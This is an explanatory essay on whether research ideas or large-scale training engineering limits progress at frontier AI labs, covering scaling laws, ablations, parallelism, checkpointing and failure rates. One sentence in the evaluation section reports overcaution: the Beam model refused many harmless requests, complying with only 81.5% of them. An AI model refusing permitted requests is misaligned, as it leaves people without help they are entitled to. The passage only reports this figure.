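# Ideas or training engineering: which skill is scarce in frontier AI labs

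## How a frontier model is made, and what the dispute is about

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model takes weeks of computation on thousands of specialized chips. The work requires both devising methods that will make the next model better than the last and keeping the computation correct and running. People who build these models disagree about which of these skills is in shorter supply and so limits progress. Some think there are too few researchers with good new ideas, while others think there are too few engineers who can run stable, efficient training on tens of thousands of chips. Still others reject the choice, either because they think the same people need both skills or because they think the supply of chips is the real limit.

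Labs publish little about how this work goes. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Reflection AI, a lab that lets anyone download its models, is much more open in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam trails the strongest models of its year, but the report gives enough detail to follow a single improvement from start to finish.

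### One change, from proposal to release

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers hold 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them to process each token (a word or part of one). Without correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts delay the rest. A common remedy is to add a bias to each expert's score and adjust it during training, raising it for idle experts and lowering it for overloaded ones. Reflection AI's team found that routing could still become unstable late in a large run. They suspected that once routing has settled, adjustments as large as the early ones may only disturb it. So they proposed keeping the adjustment size at 0.001 while training warms up and then shrinking it along a cosine curve to zero at the last step.

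**Idea generation** means proposing such a change, which could be a new method, architecture, objective or kind of data that could make models better. Someone must then write it into the training code. Nick Joseph, who ran pretraining at Anthropic, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that researchers there began with cheap versions of an experiment and worked up to expensive ones. A simple idea might take a day, while a complicated one might take months.

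The small-scale tests are mostly ablations, in which a team trains the same small model with and without a change, so that any difference has one cause. Reflection ran them at several model sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the learned numbers that the model uses for any one token), below a target of 23 billion. Researchers decide what to compare and on what data. The choice of data is tricky because Beam's main run would use its code data more than twice on average, whereas a small model trained briefly on the same dataset would use each page at most once. Reflection therefore cut the small models' data in proportion, so that a change that helps only on fresh data would not pass. Engineers build the software that launches these runs, holds everything else fixed and scores the results.

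Experiments use up **compute**, the amount of calculation available for them and for training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training a model with only 3 billion parameters, reports that the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip most labs train on) and that ablations and debugging took another 161,280. The team ran over 100 ablations and still could not test everything. Intuition was also a poor guide. Scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse even though they look like ideal training text. All this makes it valuable to have **research taste**, which is good judgment about which ideas deserve an experiment, what a result means, and when to give up.

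A gain on a small model is worth having only if it survives on a large one. To judge this, labs use a **scaling law**, a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. OpenAI and Reflection both used the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), C is compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Reflection fits this curve to models trained on the old recipe, then works out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the changed model's loss. Dividing by the compute that the changed model really used gives the change's compute efficiency:

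CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

If the old recipe needs 110 units of compute to reach a given loss and a changed recipe needs 100, the change scores 1.1. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise. It accepts a change if the gain holds at successive sizes and the change doesn't harm stability or test results. Over years, many such gains add up to progress in **algorithmic efficiency**, the reduction in compute needed to reach the same performance as methods improve.

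OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and made the prediction shortly after the run began. Engineering made this possible, because OpenAI had built software and optimization methods that behave predictably across scales. It had done so because extensive tuning of a model that size was not feasible. Loss is easier to forecast than performance on specific tasks. On a set of programming problems, the forecasts were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

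Settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) also have to be transferred from small models to large ones. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that a full search on a large model is often prohibitively expensive, so developers search on a small one and rescale the settings they find. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the final scale-up as the easy part because larger models are less sensitive to their settings, though it concedes that extrapolation has statistical limits. Hugging Face's team is more wary. In its experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out with confidence, but one that helps needs longer trials on something closer to the final model.

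Changes that pass separately can also clash when combined. Reflection AI periodically combined many proposed changes and trained the next larger model with them. If the result matched the projection, the combination became the new baseline. Researchers choose which changes to include and interpret any shortfall, and engineers have to rule out a fault in the code or the machines. Joseph said in his 80,000 Hours interview that when more compute fails to produce a better model, it is hard to know whether somebody has made a mistake or the method has reached a limit.

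**Pretraining** comes next. In this first and usually longest training stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and covered 23.8 trillion tokens. By this point researchers have fixed the model's shape, the data mixture and the schedule of settings, so they mostly have to decide whether an odd-looking curve calls for action. The daily work is **training engineering**, which means building and running the software and hardware systems that keep a very large training job correct, fast and uninterrupted. Engineers divide the model among the chips, save its state at intervals, and restart the job from the last saved state when something breaks, which can happen several times a day in a run of this size.

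Two measures describe how efficiently a training run uses its time and hardware. **Effective training time** is the share of a job's elapsed time spent on training progress that is kept. Reflection AI, which calls it goodput, reports 77% for the whole run and 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps, after a batch of fixes. **Hardware utilization** is the share of the chips' theoretical peak computing rate used for the model's own arithmetic. Beam's was 21% at steady speed and 18% including the slow minutes after each restart. Multiplying 77% by 18% shows that about 14% of the theoretical peak went into progress that Reflection kept.

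With the new routing schedule, the busiest expert carried only 1.04 times an even share of the work at the end of pretraining. Reflection credits the schedule with a significant improvement in stability. This figure doesn't establish how much the schedule contributed, because the team also used other balancing measures and nobody trains a second full-size model for comparison.

**Post-training** is the later training, including reinforcement learning, that shapes the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. Between pretraining and post-training, Reflection added a shorter stage that increased the amount of text Beam can handle at once to a million tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and successful attempts earn a reward that guides its next update. Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks, on about 10,500 GPUs. Researchers choose the tasks and decide what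 earns a reward. Engineers run one group of machines that generates attempts and another that learns from them, along with isolated environments where the model's code can run without doing damage. Small numerical differences between the two groups of machines can spoil the learning, and Reflection reduced them by computing the model's last layer at higher precision. It is hard to say whether that was a research finding or an engineering fix.

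Labs evaluate a model at every stage, most importantly before release. Researchers pick the tests and decide what result is good enough, and engineers make the tests run reliably. Some of these decisions involve trade-offs. On Reflection's own safety tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so somebody had to judge the refusals of harmless requests tolerable before Reflection published the model.

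### Real roles, and why job titles do not separate the skills

OpenAI's GPT-4 report ends with a list of who worked on what, which still gives an unusually clear view of how a frontier lab divides its work. It names 18 core contributors to pretraining and their roles. Nick Ryder led architecture and data, and Qiming Yuan led the sourcing and processing of datasets. Trevor Cai was "throughput lead", responsible for speed, and Kyle Kosic was "uptime and stability lead". Michael Petrov led hardware correctness, which means making sure the machines compute the right answers, because a faulty chip can return wrong numbers without crashing. Longer lists follow for distributed training infrastructure, for optimization and architecture, and for "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment have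 their own sections.

Many names appear under more than one heading. Of the 18 core contributors, 15 are also among the 23 people who watched the run, including Ryder. Yuan, the dataset lead, is also among the 23 and appears again under distributed training infrastructure. Jakub Pachocki, who led the whole pretraining effort and its optimization work, is on the infrastructure list too. The headings therefore separate tasks much better than they separate people. No heading covers coming up with the idea, and the names under most headings are in alphabetical order, so the list cannot show whose contribution was hardest to replace.

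Later contributor lists tend to include less detail about what each person did. For o1, a reasoning model that came after GPT-4, OpenAI sorted the people under "Reasoning Research" into foundational contributors, leadership and core contributors, which describes their standing more than their work. Reflection lists Beam's contributors alphabetically, without roles.

Job titles have the same weakness. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, Anthropic places the role "at the boundary between research and engineering" and asks for people whose ideal split between the two is roughly 50/50. The duties include designing experiments to improve training efficiency, adding new architectures to the code, debugging hardware and networks, and responding to emergencies on evenings and weekends while a model trains. A "researcher" elsewhere may spend weeks working an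 idea into the code. Idea generation, research taste and training engineering are therefore better understood as kinds of work, and one person may do two or all three in the same afternoon.

### What "scarce" can mean

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "scarce", which people use in at least three senses.

A skill is **rare** if few people have it. Anthropic tells applicants in the same advertisement that what they learn on the team will compound "in ways that can't be easily transferred". If that is right, experience of very large runs will stay rare for as long as few organizations carry them out. But a skill's rarity is little evidence that progress depends on it, since labs have no use for some rare skills.

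A **bottleneck** is the input that would speed progress most if a lab had a little more of it, given the current amounts of the others. A skill is **limiting** when it is a bottleneck. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph said that people and time, more than compute or data, were probably Anthropic's main bottlenecks. He was speaking about one company in May 2024, and "people" in his answer includes both those who have ideas and those who carry them out.

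A skill can also be **highly paid**. Anthropic offers £250,000 to £435,000 a year for the London role, before equity. Pay that high shows that employers expect a great deal from the work and that rivals would bid for the same people. It does not show which skill they are bidding for when the job calls for both, and a lab might also pay heavily to keep someone whose work is not currently a bottleneck.

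A skill can be essential without being a bottleneck. Suppose a lab's researchers come up with eight changes a month that deserve a large trial, its engineers can run twelve such trials a month, and it has enough chips for twenty. No trial would run without the engineers, but hiring another would add none, because they can already run four more than the researchers propose. One more good idea would add a trial.

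The engineers may still belong to the lab's **critical pool**, the people whose absence would noticeably slow frontier progress because others could not soon replace them. If half of them left, taking half the engineering capacity with them, and replacements took a year to train, the lab would drop from eight trials a month to six. If everyone stayed and the researchers began to find eighteen good changes a month, engineering would become the bottleneck, even though the engineers' skill had not changed.

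## The case that good ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever thinks AI companies are now in roughly the position of the imaginary lab above, able to test more good ideas than they have. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, and he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a small research lab he co-founded in 2024. He explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*.

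### How scaling crowded out ideas

Sutskever divides recent AI history into two periods, though he is unsure of the exact dates. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 gave companies a recipe for building better models, which was to put more data and compute into a larger network. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas paying researchers to come up with something new might produce nothing. So everyone started to do the same thing, and he says the result is a world with "more companies than ideas".

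Sutskever expects the current training recipe to keep improving models, but he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. The supply of pretraining data is finite. Reinforcement learning gives companies something else to scale, but it requires long attempts that use a lot of compute and produce relatively little learning. He thinks the basic problem is that models are far worse than people at generalizing what they learn to new situations. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like an extreme version of the first.

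Sutskever lists several bottlenecks for a company that wants to try something different, including ideas and the ability to bring them to life, which takes compute and engineering. In the 1990s, he says, people had pretty good ideas but only enough compute for tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. Compute has since grown so much that he finds it far from obvious that proving an idea takes a great deal more. He and his co-authors built AlexNet on two GPUs. By his count, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 8 to 64 GPUs to develop, and he guesses that 64 GPUs of that time would equal about two of today's. He also cites ResNet, another image-recognition network, and says that even OpenAI's o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy project in the world.

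CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, a press account of the interview, overstates his claim in its headline that AI's bottleneck is "ideas, not compute". His claim is about the search for a different approach. He grants that more compute helps a company build the very best system, and that it becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm.

The resemblance between companies' models may not mean that they have run short of ideas. Sutskever himself gives another explanation later in the interview, which is that companies pretrain on largely the same data. Secrecy also makes ideas look scarcer than they are to outsiders, who see only finished products. Sutskever says he has opinions about what would make models generalize better but can't discuss them, and other labs presumably have unpublished ideas of their own.

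His account of company incentives also suggests a remedy. If ideas are few because companies found scaling a safer investment, then paying people to explore should produce more of them. Investors have begun to do this. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs founded over two years. Together they raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Investors clearly believe in the search, but it will take some years to learn whether a lack of funding was all that held back new ideas.

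### Rare ideas

People who say good ideas are scarce may mean that few people come up with ideas that would work, that few people can pick those ideas out from the rest, or that further progress needs a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building and training models. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

People who think that ideas themselves are rare often use a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He made it in March 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, says he claimed that many algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and were only "a few lines of code".

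A few lines of code can be worth a great deal. A change that makes training 1.1 times as compute-efficient saves $100 million on a run that would have cost $1.1 billion, and it saves money again on every later run. Amodei was talking about espionage, and meant that a spy could easily carry such a secret away. The length of the code doesn't show how hard it was to find, since a few lines may be the result of one lucky afternoon or of two years of failed experiments.

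Short secrets also don't have to come from idea generation. Reflection's fix for its reinforcement learning, computing the last layer at higher precision, might also take only a few lines, and an engineer hunting for a numerical fault could well find it. In the same talk, Amodei praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for producing the same kind of "engineering innovations" as the leading American labs. He saw DeepSeek's low costs as part of a familiar trend in which the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold each year. If he is right, several companies are finding useful improvements at a steady rate. This suggests that ideas in general are not severely scarce, although large and surprising ones could still be rare.

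Patel also asked Sutskever what a lab would gain from many copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because a lab wants people who think differently. On this view, labs are short of researchers who think differently from one another, and hiring another hundred with the same training and habits would do little to relieve that shortage.

### Rare judgment

Patel ended the 2025 interview by asking what research taste is. Sutskever answered that he is guided by an aesthetic sense of how AI should be, which he gets from thinking about people and the brain. The hard part is choosing the right features to imitate. The brain's folds probably don't matter, but its large number of neurons seems to, so an artificial neuron is a good idea. He looks for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, and he becomes more confident as he finds more of these together.

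This confidence matters most when an experiment fails. The idea may be wrong, or the code may contain an unnoticed bug. A researcher who always trusts the data will drop some correct ideas because of bugs. Sutskever says he keeps debugging because of a strong prior belief that something like this has to work.

A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. Let p be the researcher's initial probability that the idea is right, and let b be the probability that a hidden bug ruins the experiment. Assume that a wrong idea always fails and that a right idea fails only because of a bug. After a failure, the probability that the idea is right is

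P(right | failure) = pb / (pb + 1 − p)

Suppose 30% of first attempts contain such a bug. A researcher who was 80% confident in the idea should still be about 55% confident after a failure and should keep looking for a bug. One who was 20% confident should drop to about 7% and probably move on. The difference comes entirely from their earlier judgment. If better engineering cuts the bug rate to 5%, the first researcher's confidence should fall to about 17% after a single failure. So research taste is most valuable where experiments are unreliable, and some of its value comes from making up for imperfect engineering.

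Sutskever's account fits a stubborn researcher with a bad idea just as well, since such a person also has a firm belief, finds it beautiful, and blames bugs for every failure. An observer could distinguish this person from someone with good judgment only by a long record of results, and few people have worked on enough major projects to have one. Patel put the question to Sutskever because Sutskever's record includes AlexNet and GPT-3. That record is decent evidence of his good judgment, but it doesn't show much about how many others would demonstrate the same judgment if they had the same opportunities.

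### What Sutskever said in 2023

Sutskever gave a rather different view when Patel interviewed him at OpenAI in 2023. In a part of the conversation that Patel titled "New ideas are overrated", he asked Sutskever how his work divided between making training runs go well and coming up with new ideas. Sutskever called whole new ideas "a modest part of the work" and said that understanding the results was even more important. Neural networks behave in ways that are hard to explain, so researchers spend much of their time working out what caused an unexpected result and which experiment to run next.

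The two interviews mostly concern different questions, so this is less of a change of mind than it appears. In 2023 Sutskever was describing how a researcher spends the day, and in 2025 he was describing what holds back the industry. An activity can take little time and still be what limits progress. Even in 2023, when Patel asked about AI systems doing AI research, Sutskever said that the bottleneck there was good ideas and good insights. He also conceded that a lot of time goes into new ideas and described understanding as closely related to coming up with them, though he thought understanding was "where the real action takes place".

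In 2023 he described the work on ImageNet, the image collection that AlexNet learned from, as "a new understanding of very old things". Neural networks were old, and so was backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters after an error. The breakthrough was to see that a big network trained this way could do many things. He expected future breakthroughs to look equally obvious afterwards. If this is how discoveries usually happen, many of the ideas are already in print, and the rare ability is recognizing which of them will work and under what conditions. Both interviews are therefore better evidence that good judgment is rare than that few people have ideas.

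He changed his mind to some extent about the current paradigm. In 2023 he expected it to go "really, really far", though he thought it probably wouldn't be the final form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He also said that data would eventually run out and researchers would then need other ways to improve models. By 2025 he was saying that current methods would go some distance and then peter out, and he could reasonably claim that the data shortage he had predicted was arriving. His interests had also changed. In 2023 he was chief scientist at a company that led in scaling, and by 2025 he was raising money for a smaller one that could compete only if ideas mattered more than scale. He may still be right, but this change is a reason to look for support from people with different interests.

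### A missing paradigm

Demis Hassabis is one such person. He co-founded Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* lists him as chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He has access to far more compute than Sutskever and doesn't need to argue that a small lab can win.

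Demis Hassabis also thinks something is missing. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience after training, "has not been cracked yet". In April he added memory and reasoning to the list of unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. An unsigned summary of his interviews that spring, *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), reports that he saw a 50% chance that AGI would take one or two more key breakthroughs and was almost certain that existing components would be part of AGI. The summary is a weak source, but if it is right, his position is much milder than Sutskever's.

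A person can think AI needs breakthroughs without thinking ideas are the bottleneck. Hassabis holds the first view, but the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he named compute as the biggest bottleneck in an April interview. A lab may have a dozen plausible approaches to continual learning but too few chips to try them all at a meaningful size. More chips would then be the quickest way to get the breakthrough it needs.

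By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in the year. He apparently doesn't expect it to take long to find whatever he thinks is still missing. Sutskever's estimate in 2025 was 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Kavukcuoglu credits a recent leap in Google's models to AI systems that help build their successors. Such improvements count against any prediction that current methods would stall quickly. They count less against Sutskever, who said that the models would keep improving and that even stalled companies might earn stupendous revenue. He claims that these methods will never produce a learner as capable as a person, and benchmark results from the next year or two are unlikely to settle that.

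### How an idea proves itself

Patel's main objection in 2025 was that if SSI had 50 ideas, it might not be able to tell which was the next transformer and which were brittle without the compute of a frontier lab. He said the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it and built on it as it was shown to work at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed with this history.

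Sutskever answered that SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, has research compute closer to its rivals' than the companies' budgets suggest. Larger companies raise more, but they use much of their compute to serve customers and assign engineers and researchers to product features. He also said that someone doing something different does not need the largest possible scale to prove it.

Sutskever's claim about budgets is the weaker of the two. Patel pointed out that OpenAI alone was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large labs split their compute among many projects. This is fair, because compute per idea matters more than the total, but he gave no figures. A large lab can also move its compute to a single project when a result looks promising, and a small lab has no such reserve.

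His claim about scale is better, within limits. A small experiment can show that an effect exists, and the effect may be too big to miss if the idea is different enough, but the experiment can't show that the effect survives in a model a thousand times larger. Hugging Face's team found that small models were good at ruling changes out and much worse at confirming them. Confirmation is the harder problem for an idea meant to replace the current paradigm, because nobody has yet fitted a scaling law to the new method.

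Nvidia, the chipmaker, invested in SSI in July 2026, and *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. This can be read as support for his argument, because a small lab found something on a modest budget and then sought more compute. But it also supports Patel's objection, because SSI still has to show that the idea works at a larger scale and needed a partner to do that.

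Nvidia agreed to the deal after getting what Exame calls rare access to SSI's secret research. That makes the deal better evidence than an ordinary investment, but not neutral evidence, because Nvidia was also winning a customer from a rival. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips. As of July, SSI had given no public demonstration in its two years of existence. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one might be close. Outsiders can't judge whether SSI had enough compute to find a good idea until it shows its results.

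### What small founding experiments leave out

AlexNet and the transformer each gave a convincing early result on a few dozen chips or fewer, but that doesn't show that ideas this good are easy to find. Both are famous because they worked, and a list of famous successes leaves out the experiments that other people ran in the same years and abandoned. The compute and labor needed to find such an idea include those failed experiments, no matter who ran them.

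To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one of Patel's 50 ideas works at large scale, a small trial uses 1 unit of compute, and a large trial uses 100. The good idea passes its small trial, and so does one in ten of the bad ones. A lab that tries everything uses 50 units on small trials. It then has to run large trials on the good idea and about five bad ones, which takes roughly another 590. The total is about 640 units, but years later people will remember that the winning idea first worked in an experiment that used 1.

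A researcher with excellent taste could discard 40 of the 49 bad ideas without testing them and never discard the good one. With her, the same lab would run 10 small trials and, on average, about two large ones, for a total of 200 units, saving more than two-thirds of the compute. This is the best argument for Sutskever's side that the small experiments can support, and it is about selecting ideas. It also shows that taste and compute can partly replace each other, because a lab with few chips needs better judgment than a lab with many. That may be why the head of a small lab talks about taste and the former head of a large one talks about compute.

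Another limitation of the examples is that work done on a few chips can still take a lot of engineering. Sutskever recalled in 2023 that ImageNet was huge when it came out and very difficult to use. He added that as GPUs get bigger, training a network takes less engineering effort and researchers don't need to optimize their code as much. In 2012 they still had to, and two GPUs were enough for AlexNet partly because its authors could get so much work out of them.

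## The case that engineers who can run very large training jobs are scarce

Frontier labs have to get as much work as they can out of tens of thousands of GPUs at once. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, thinks many of the critical problems in AI development come from this work, which he described in the Y Combinator interview *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (September 2025).

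### What Joseph and Luan say

Joseph credits progress mainly to "scale and careful science of the basics" and less to totally new ideas. Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, a machine-written summary of the interview, reports his view that many critical problems concern infrastructure rather than machine learning itself. Anthropic met such problems early, and its team wrote its own software for distributed training instead of relying on ready-made tools. The team also wrote its own profilers, which show where a job spends its time, to follow jobs that ran on many machines. To get more speed from the chips, it worked out how a cloud provider had laid out its data centre.

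Joseph said that "very few people" can "own that whole stack", from how a model learns down to how the bytes should move between machines, and that he finds them hard to hire. Growth adds to the difficulty because a large team hires specialists, who improve their own part of the system but may lose sight of the rest.

David Luan made a related argument a month earlier. He had led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then led Google's work on language models. At the time of the interview he ran Amazon's AGI lab. He told Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that a frontier lab's job is to "build a factory that repeatedly churns out increasingly better models". Such a lab works on the systems and processes it will use for every later model, rather than trying one tweak after another on its next model. One improvement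 to those systems helps all the ideas that come afterwards.

Luan also explained why a lab can't simply hire more people to produce its models. In ordinary software, one engineer can write the save feature while another handles cloud storage, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Training produces a single model, so what one person does in pretraining affects what another does in reinforcement learning and what a third does to make the model run fast, sometimes in unpredictable ways. He therefore wants small teams that include a few people who have learned from previous training runs.

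Both men managed the work they described, and people usually know the difficulties of their own work best. Luan also said in the same interview that four crucial research problems remain before AGI, so he did not think engineering alone was enough.

### Splitting a model across chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta, including a model with 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 4 terabytes. The software that updates them after each batch of data commonly needs six times that much additional memory, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The total is 28 terabytes, which would fill 350 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before the model processed any data. Engineers therefore have to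 divide the model as well as the data, usually by combining several methods.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model, called replicas, train on different data at the same time. Each replica computes a gradient, which says how its share of the data would change the parameters. The replicas then average their gradients and all make the same update. *SPARe* (2026), a paper about training on more than 100,000 GPUs, gives the rule for N replicas as

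ḡ = (1/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

The average needs every term, so if one replica fails, an ordinary job stops.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a single layer across several chips. Each chip multiplies part of a large table of numbers, and the chips then combine their results. They need very fast connections because they do this at every layer. Expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models such as Beam, puts different experts on different chips. Each token travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back.

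Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive groups of layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The later stations wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

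(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With four stages, splitting the work into 12 pieces wastes 20% of the time, while splitting it into 60 wastes less than 5%. But if the pieces are too small, each chip processes them less efficiently.

Engineers can combine these methods, which multiplies the number of GPUs needed. One of ByteDance's small examples uses two-way tensor, four-way pipeline and four-way data parallelism, which takes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 GPUs. On a large cluster, engineers also have to decide which chips hold which parts. In Meta's network, a message between two racks in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps all the chips of one replica close together and sends only the gradients, which tolerate delay better, between buildings.

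Beam's hardware utilization was only 21%, partly because chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data. Wan and colleagues find that choices based on small tests are often poor at large scale, so engineers can't settle the best parallel arrangement in advance. ByteDance's engineers keep tuning while the model trains. In one job on 1,000 GPUs, their changes and machine faults led to 28 separate runs in ten days. Utilization rose as the engineers changed the parallel arrangement and merged small GPU operations into larger ones.

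### What failures cost

Chips and cables break often enough to matter. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's experience with Llama 3, a 2024 model that trained for 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, with an interruption every 2.78 hours on average. If each chip fails at the same rate in a larger cluster, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. For 100,000 GPUs it would be

2.78 hours × 16,384/100,000 ≈ 27 minutes

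After a failure, every machine in an ordinary job goes back to the last saved state, or checkpoint. Engineers must choose how often to save. Let S be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves, and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share S/T of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so the job has to repeat T/2 of work once in every M. The share of time lost is therefore about

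S/T + T/(2M)

Frequent saves make the first term large and rare saves make the second term large. The total is smallest when

T = √(2SM)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly interval. A job that uses it loses a fraction √(2S/M) of its time. If a save takes one minute, the Llama 3 cluster should save every 18 minutes and will lose about 11%. The cluster of 100,000 should save about every 7 minutes and will lose about 27%.

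The formula covers only saving and repeated work. It leaves out the time needed to find the fault, replace the machine and restart the job. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes on nearly 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten them. They put the time between failures at this scale at 18 minutes, so a ten-minute restart left only 8 minutes in every 18 for training. That is an effective training time of 44%, before subtracting the work that the job must repeat.

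Larger clusters fail more often, and they also take longer to restart after each failure. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the time grew roughly twelvefold while the number of GPUs grew sixfold.

Failure rates are hard to predict too. *Chameleon* (2025), a paper on fault tolerance, cites about 110 faults in two months for OPT-175B, a language model trained on 992 GPUs. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the time between interruptions gives a measure that accounts for job size. The figure below for Meta's 32,000-GPU job assumes the usual eight GPUs per server.

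| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-days per interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 13 hours | 540 | *Chameleon* |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 2.78 hours | 1,900 | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 3,500 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta's largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 1,250 | Salpekar and colleagues |

Reliability per chip seems to have improved more than sixfold between OPT-175B and the 32,000-GPU job, though the comparison is rough because the counts don't all include the same kinds of interruption. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the progress to earlier work on particular faults and to quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Reliability per chip then got worse at 100,000 GPUs. A simple projection from the 32,000-GPU job would give one failure every 50 minutes, but they give one every 18 minutes.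 They call this number an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it may not be exact. If it is roughly right, an engineer who had run the smaller job very well would have badly underestimated how often the larger one would fail.

### Training through a failure

Engineers have found ways to avoid most of this loss. Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system ByteDance used to keep effective training time at 97% during a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. It can save the training state after every step because it copies the state into the memory of other machines when the network would otherwise be idle. The copying slows training by less than 0.9%, and after a failure, at most about one step of work has to be repeated.

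After that, most of the remaining loss comes from finding the fault and restarting. If ByteRobust can narrow the trouble down to a group of machines, it removes the whole group and resumes training, and engineers look for the exact fault afterwards. Spare machines stand ready with their software loaded. ByteDance estimates from past failure rates how many machines are likely to fail together, and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases. Since the system may remove a whole group at once, it stores each machine's backup outside that group.

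Meta's engineers built FT-HSDP for training on 100,000 GPUs. It lets healthy replicas continue while a broken one recovers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), an earlier Meta paper, explains why this required a redesign. Meta had been spreading one copy of the parameters across all the machines to save memory, which left no spare copy to continue with. Its engineers worked with model researchers to give each group of machines its own full copy.

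FT-HSDP runs 10 to 20 replicas with thousands of GPUs in each. If a GPU fails during a training step, the other replicas detect the failure after 60 seconds without a response. Each then checks whether all its own GPUs have finished exchanging gradients. If so, it updates its parameters and continues; otherwise, it discards the gradients and retries the step. Meanwhile, the failed replica restarts on new machines.

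The returning replica then has to catch up with replicas that are still training. Salpekar and colleagues solved this by having it copy the parameters from the end of step 99 while the healthy replicas train on step 100. When the replicas add up their gradients, the returning one contributes zero, which doesn't change the sum. It then receives the sum and makes the same update as the others. All replicas start step 101 with identical parameters, and the healthy ones don't have to wait for the copying.

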